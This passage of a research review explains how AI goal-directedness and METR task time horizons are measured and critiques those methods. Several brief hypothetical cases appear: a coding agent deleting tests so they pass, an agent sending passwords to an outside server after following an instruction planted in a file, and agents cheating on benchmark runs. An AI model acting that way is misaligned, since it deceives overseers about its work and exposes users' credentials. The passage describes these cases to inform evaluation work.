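For a system that makes several decisions, the formula adds up the gains:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln p_β(d) − ln(1/k)) ].

In this formula, d is the option the system takes at a decision, k is the number of options it had, and E is the average over the situations it meets and its choices in them. The result is at least zero, because β = 0 reproduces the random prediction, and at most the sum of ln k over all decisions, because no prediction can do better than giving every choice a probability of 1. The maximum is therefore 0.69 for one two-way choice and 6.93 for ten, so a long task can produce a higher score just because it provides more evidence.

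If the system can't affect an outcome, its MEG for that outcome is zero. Suppose the mouse gets the same amount of cheese whichever way it goes. Both moves then have the same expected utility, so the formula gives each a probability of one half, whatever β is. Even if the mouse always goes left, the formula predicts its moves no better than random guessing does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to how such behavioural definitions handle odd cases. In a grid without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. The same happens if the "cheese" is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They worry that these definitions would then count any system as pursuing things outside its influence. But MEG is zero in both cases, provided the tester gives both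 moves the same utility. Zero seems right for behaviour that provides no evidence of the goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is absent, because a mouse that would chase cheese if there were any also scores zero in an empty grid.

MEG gives the same score, 0.69, to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese and one that always runs to it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

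They also tried MEG in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the MEG score of the best possible route fell, because more routes now did well and doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target.

A tester who doesn't know the goal can use MEG by specifying a set of possible utility functions, calculating the score for each and keeping the highest. For the mouse there are effectively three utility functions: it prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. In larger problems a neural network can represent the utility function, but the search may miss the best candidate, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the maximum.

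The search also depends on what the utility functions may refer to. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The tester has to choose outcomes in the world and be able to run different policies there to see what happens. For complex systems, the calculation may also be impractically large.

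### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be trying hard with a poor sense of smell, or have an excellent nose and little interest in cheese. MEG gives both the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal that somebody gives it:

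GD = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random).

All the terms are average results on the task. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, and can measure the blocks only imprecisely. Picking blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm. Given how accurately this model can measure, it could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A second model measures so badly that it could average only 16 cm, and it does average 16 cm. Its GD is 1, although its towers are shorter. (These heights are invented for illustration.)

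The actual experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, in four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
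| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, despite random slips and irrelevant text | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand | All five |

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability on its own. For the first task, they recorded the model's errors when it was asked only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower, drawing errors for each attempt from those records and always choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

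Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both appeared to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the shortfall was within the margin of error.

Often the models took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times as part of a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. The length of the text that the models had to process did not explain the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it performed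 well below its estimated ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a separate test of whether they kept rebuilding a tower that fell down. This supports treating goal-directedness as a fairly stable property of a model, at least in block-stacking tasks.

Everitt and colleagues describe the models' missing measurements as an unwillingness to make the effort. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises AI research for this kind of language, which implies that models have beliefs, preferences and goals. Everitt and colleagues also mention a plainer explanation, that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model could then score low because a learned habit or another goal conflicts with careful measuring.

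The score can also be too high, because it relies on models making a full effort when they do the small jobs separately. A model that is careless on those jobs too will seem less able than it is, so its performance on the whole task will look closer to the best it could do.

The online commentary *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind) takes a different view of the same results, concluding that the test is mostly saturated. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. If so, the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's responses. Comparing current models would require harder tasks that still split neatly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole,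 and most office work doesn't split that way.

### Looking inside a model

A test based only on behaviour can mistake a false belief for a lack of effort. If a mouse wrongly thinks the cheese is on the left, it makes sense for it to go left. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal states as well as its moves. The team studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved one square at a time to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

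On average, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal. The share fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the layout of the task rather than following a fixed habit such as moving right.

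Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the grids. In one set, the agent needed the key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in 100% of runs. In a second set, they removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71% compared with 76%).

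When the model fetches the key to open the door, it chooses its own means. Fetching the useless key comes closest in these experiments to pursuing an outcome that nobody assigned, but it is weak evidence that the model chose its own goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. The instructions also explained the symbols for keys and doors, so the model may have fetched the useless key in case it was needed.

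The internal part of the study used probes, which are small programs trained to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. One probe reconstructed the grid, square by square, from the activations just before the model began to reason about its move. It classified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%.

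A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right in 66% of cases using activations from after reasoning, compared with 42% using those from before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Activations from before reasoning worked better for sequences of five moves or more, though the first five predicted moves were all correct in only 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift during reasoning from a rough map and a longer plan to the choice of the next move.

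Arghal and colleagues also used the probes to judge moves against the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal in the grid that the probe reconstructed. The researchers conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. If the reconstructed map were a good record of the model's beliefs, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. But 82.5% of moves were optimal in the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% in the real one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe lost information by reducing the agent and the goal to a single position each. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing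 more positions also makes more moves fit by chance. Some mistakes will also look optimal by chance in a wrong map, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

There is also no firm evidence that the model uses the information the probes found. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer where the probes had read them, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The study therefore shows that the model's internal states contain information about the goal's location and the coming moves, which behaviour alone could not show, but it does not find the goal itself.

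Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could find a system's goal by examining its internal processes. Different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different processes, so what a probe learns from one may not apply to another. A system may also pursue a goal without representing it, as a mouse might pursue cheese after learning only to look for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that goals may not have a recognisable signature in a model's weights. It is weaker evidence about activations in a single model, from which Arghal and colleagues' probes did extract useful information.

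### Which goal, and in whose description?

Each of these tests requires an exact statement of the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard consider this the deeper problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not settle for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Each description fits its behaviour in the original grid. Similarly, a coding agent that has repaired a hundred programs could have been trying to make the tests pass or to make the programs work, since both goals predict the same repairs.

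A tester can separate these two descriptions by creating a situation in which they imply different actions, for example by making the tests easy to delete. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there will always be a finer distinction the experiment didn't cover, and that no general method can draw them all. That seems right, but an assessor rarely needs them all. Someone deciding whether to let the agent work overnight needs to know whether it will delete tests, but not which style of repair it prefers.

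Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that measures like MEG fail when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and the other's best move depends on whether it recognises the bluff. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They propose instead that researchers watch agents in realistic simulations, where they can study features such as persistence without first defining a goal. They concede that the simulations might not match how people will use agents in future.

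In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the doubt from goals to agency in general. They argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in judging whether it causes its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. For example, an observer can describe a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens as having the goal of doing so, and nothing in its behaviour contradicts this.

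The choice of boundary matters especially for AI agents. An observer could treat the language model alone as the agent, or the model together with its scaffold. If the scaffold contains a standing instruction to fix bugs, that goal comes from outside the agent in the first case and is part of the agent in the second. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how the system works and still disagree about whether it has "its own" goal.

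Measurements of goal-directedness are not necessarily arbitrary. Two testers who agree on the boundary, the possible goals and the scoring method should get the same result. Dennett's criterion also gives them a reason to prefer the frame that predicts more. Abel and colleagues mention this option but think it unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof. MacDermott and colleagues can accept most of this, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective property but don't object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

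### Predicting a system in new situations

Even when an observer knows a system's goal, its past behaviour may not reveal what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for systems that pick the best action according to an internal model of the world. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

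Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Among the patients seen so far, A gives a good result in 40% of cases and B in 60%. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure constant. They construct two accounts of the disease that both fit everything observed so far. A would help 20% of the new patients and B 80% under the first account, compared with 80% and 40% under the second. An observer can't tell which account the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though its goal is perfectly clear.

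The uncertainty increases if the goal is hidden. The AI may have learned to pursue a stand-in, something that usually accompanied good results in training. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to the intended goal, past behaviour places no limit on what the AI might prefer. If the stand-in is present in at least 90% of cases where the result is good, the AI's preference for B over A could lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.40 to 0.80 when the observer knows the goal. Both ranges allow for a preference for either treatment.

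More encouragingly, the same work shows that observing a system in several settings narrows the range of what it might do in another. In some cases, an observer can prove that the system won't take a particular action, which could be enough for safety if that action is the dangerous one. But an observer who knows only that the new setting will differ, and not how, can't rule out any action.

Goals are harder to infer for language models than for the medical AI because neither the models' goals nor their beliefs are known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives are usually easy to guess: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. If a hungry animal walks away from food, an observer can infer that it hasn't noticed the food. If a language model does something unexpected, it may have a different goal, a false belief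 or neither. Probes like those of Arghal and colleagues are meant to identify the model's beliefs, so that researchers can infer more about its goal from its behaviour.

### Ends that nobody assigned

Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. gave their models a goal and measured how well the models pursued it. With the methods of Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al., the tester proposes possible goals and checks how well each fits the system's behavior. A system that does only what people tell it to do could score high on any of these tests, so none of them alone can show that a system chose its own goal.

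MEG could still help with an investigation. Suppose an assessor suspects that a coding agent is trying to get passwords onto an outside server. The assessor could test "a password reaches the server" as a possible goal by observing the agent in many unrelated jobs. If the agent copied a password in 90% of them, its score for that yes-or-no choice would be 0.37. But an agent that never copied one would score 0.69, because MEG also gives a high score for consistently avoiding an outcome. The assessor would need the version of the score that marks avoidance with a minus sign, and a more realistic comparison than an agent that copies passwords half the time at random.

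Even with a high positive score, the agent might have copied passwords because it followed an instruction planted in a file or because it needed to reach a database. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. A high score for an outcome therefore doesn't show whether the system pursues it as an end or as a means to something else. To find out, the assessor would have to change the circumstances, for example by removing the file or giving the agent another way to reach the database, and see whether the copying continues.

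*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares how models and people choose their own goals in a controlled setting, and finds that they choose differently. This matters for anyone who asks an AI what to aim for or uses models in place of people in surveys. But a model that picks a goal because an experimenter asked it to is still carrying out an assignment. To detect a goal that a model chose for itself, an assessor would have to think of looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may get a misleadingly low score if it strongly pursues an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

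## Measuring how long a task a system can finish alone

A system can pursue a goal single-mindedly and still be unable to reach it, so an assessor must also measure how long a task it can finish without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do the task.

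A long horizon shows that an agent can choose workable means over many steps without human approval. It isn't evidence that the agent chooses its own goals, because METR writes the instructions for every task and decides what counts as success.

### From a set of tasks to a single number

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

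METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people attempt a typical task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, less than the ordinary average of 2.3, because a geometric mean gives less weight to one slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

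METR next tries the model with different scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and picks one that suits it. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. The runs should in theory take about a day, but they take at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

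Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope k is how much the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall each time the task doubles in length. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of the slope but not the curve. The fitted h and k are the values that make the observed results most probable. Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

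If an imaginary agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, its log-odds of success on a 3-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Its chance of success is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The chance falls to 35% on a 24-hour task and 23% on a 48-hour task.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the log-odds must be ln 4 = 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, that is 2.31 doublings below 12 hours:

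80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 / k) = 12 × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 2.4 hours.

If you can tolerate one failure in five, you can give this "12-hour" agent tasks of up to about two and a half hours. The curve puts the limit at less than four minutes for one failure in a hundred, but it isn't reliable that far out. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

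### What the hours refer to

The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go where a person would write, test and revise. An agent that sorts bug reports every night could run for weeks, but it would have a very short horizon. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The parts of its long tasks are meant to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem.

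Even near its 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83% of the pairings of an AI system with a task, all the runs ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running an agent again on a task it has just failed will therefore often be a waste of money. Extra runs also add little information, and the number of different tasks matters much more.

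METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a capable person who is new to the project, like a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. An 8-hour horizon therefore represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day, even before considering how the tasks differ from ordinary jobs.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for comparing models. It treats the logistic curve as a convenient way to describe the results, which doesn't imply anything about how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder. A horizon also depends on which people's times were used and which tasks were in the set, so the label "12-hour model" holds only for those people and tasks.

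### From seven months to under four

The first results covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and used 170 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. METR's summary for general readers, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), stressed how well the time a task takes humans predicted whether a model would succeed, a relationship the measure depends on. An exponential trend fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a definite date.

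METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR used the new set to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The table gives five of these estimates, followed by the Claude Opus 4.6 figure that Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), shortly after joining METR.

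| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

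METR calculated the first five figures before it found a mistake in its method. The program that fitted the curves included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes this correction.

How fast the horizon has grown depends a lot on where one starts counting. These are the doubling times that METR calculated from the old and new tasks:

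| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. The yearly factor is about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Growth since 2023 looks faster in version 1.1 partly because its new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

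By the spring of 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The replacement came on 20 November 2026, when METR published its evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title says these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes additional tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse where the work called for judgement.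 Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year (2^(12/3.6)).

A doubling time of 3.6 months is clearly faster than the original seven. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it looks more like the recent fast trend continuing than a new jump. News reports have confused the comparison by giving four months as the original chart's doubling time. The original paper's headline figure was seven months, and four is close to the later calculation for models since 2023.

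Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found separate evidence that progress sped up on three measures of capability. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models had no external tools, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The faster trend may not hold for work that is hard to check.

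### How far to trust a single horizon

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end is more than twelve times its lower end. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, fitting the curve again, and recording how much the horizon changes. The horizon changes a lot if the estimate depends on a handful of tasks.

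To find the task length at which an agent starts to fail more often than not, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. It had hardly any left for Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

The width of the interval matters for forecasting. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 5.7-fold in the nine months from February to November 2026. An estimate of 12 hours would become 68 hours, and the two ends of the interval would become 30 hours and more than 370. That range is so wide that almost any plausible result would fall inside it, including the reported working week, taken as 40 hours.

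These intervals also leave out some sources of error. Alexander Barry examined several in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR. In one experiment, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

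Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by as much as 100%. When Barry tested the methods on families of tasks left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions. The slopes that METR estimated for individual models apparently added more noise than information.

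The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed the horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, which makes up five of the 228 tasks and covers machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of the five, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the successes were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at problems of this kind.

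A horizon also depends on the model's scaffold, as an autonomy rating does. In version 1.1, METR switched to new software for running its tests and compared it with the old software on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. That difference is well within the error range, but o3's average score was significantly lower with the new software, and so was GPT-4o's. Other models were less affected.

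### Errors in the human times

The method treats the length of each task as known, but Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, the length is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and those 31 tasks determine the horizons of the best models.

Even measured times vary widely. Barry calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at 16 hours based on an expert's estimate could easily take 4 hours or 64.

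Errors in the estimated task lengths make the best models look better than they are. Some tasks are listed among the longest only because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks are on average shorter than their listed times. One method of correcting for this reduced the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced them by 10 to 15%.

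Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four engineers try a task, two finish in six hours, and two give up after eight. METR records six hours, although a typical engineer would evidently need longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If the times are systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28.

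METR suspects that its times overstate how long a task would take an expert who already knows the project. Nobody has shown which of these errors is largest, and I would be surprised if they cancelled out.

### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler's main result is that the doubling time hardly moves. Every variation of the analysis changed it by less than 10%, including those that shifted the horizons themselves a long way. The arithmetic explains why. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

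log₂ h = a + d/D,

where d is the date and D is the doubling time. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor. Correcting the error subtracts log₂ 2.3, or about 1.2, from a, and leaves D alone. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 1.2 doublings amount to a little over four months of progress. Someone forecasting when agents will manage month-long tasks can live with that. A developer that has promised to act when a horizon passes 40 hours needs the level, which is the weaker part of the evidence.

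An error that changes with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger engineers had done the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured growth would be too slow. For example, if each true doubling were measured as only nine-tenths of a doubling, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 3.2 months.

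The matching figures of 196 days from METR's two versions are also not independent confirmation, because the versions overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that the two data sets share, and the longer trend in version 1.1 takes its earliest estimates from version 1.0. For models since 2023, where METR could compare the versions more directly, the new tasks cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's check. The trend seems fairly robust to mistakes in timing people, but less robust to the choice of tasks.

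### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI system. METR's formula assumes that they are, because the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with every doubling. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve f that can never go down but can be steep in some places and flat in others:

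ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

Each AI system has its own ability α, while β and the curve f are the same for all 26 systems in the data. A second version of the analysis also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, so one task can be harder than another of the same length.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was, on average, barely harder for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both versions of the curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores calculated.

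This mostly changes the estimates for earlier systems. The improvement is concentrated in those from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth. They also plotted the abilities α without converting them to hours, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They suggest that METR's straight line may have been tracking general ability at software tasks all along, expressed in minutes and hours.

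Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks is more important now. The line relating task length to difficulty may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours that the old tasks covered. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult for an agent than two-day tasks, a modest improvement could make the horizon leap from two days to two weeks. If difficulty instead rises steeply with length, real progress would look like a stall. They recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside the horizons, so that readers can see whether a new model has just crossed a flat stretch or a steep one.

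### Tasks that take weeks or months

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. Agents had already produced a working web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). These jobs would take a person weeks or months, although they had unusually precise specifications.

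Cotra argues that very long tasks may be bundles of shorter ones, in the way that a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. She bases this on how people divide work. Several engineers couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything the last one revealed. Building a simple browser game takes about a day and splits a little better, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually splits well, and a project of several years almost always has to be split.

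If that were entirely true, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign pieces to others, and written records would replace the overall understanding that people on a human team keep in their heads. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap enough to run, and patient enough, to keep far more thorough records than people do, so this approach might work for a surprising range of software.

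This also creates a problem for METR's rules, which exclude work that splits trivially into independent pieces, because longer tasks that qualify are harder to find. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. A year's work for one person that fifty people could finish in two weeks would then count as a two-week task, while a proof that took one mathematician a year would still count as a year if extra colleagues could not have sped it up.

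## Checking what task benchmarks leave out

Few jobs are like the tasks used to measure time horizons, which come with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. An assessor can't tell from a 40-hour time horizon whether the model can do work that is hard to score, or whether anyone would pay for what it produces. The model may also have succeeded at some tasks by cheating, and the test may have required no initiative.

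### Work that a program cannot score

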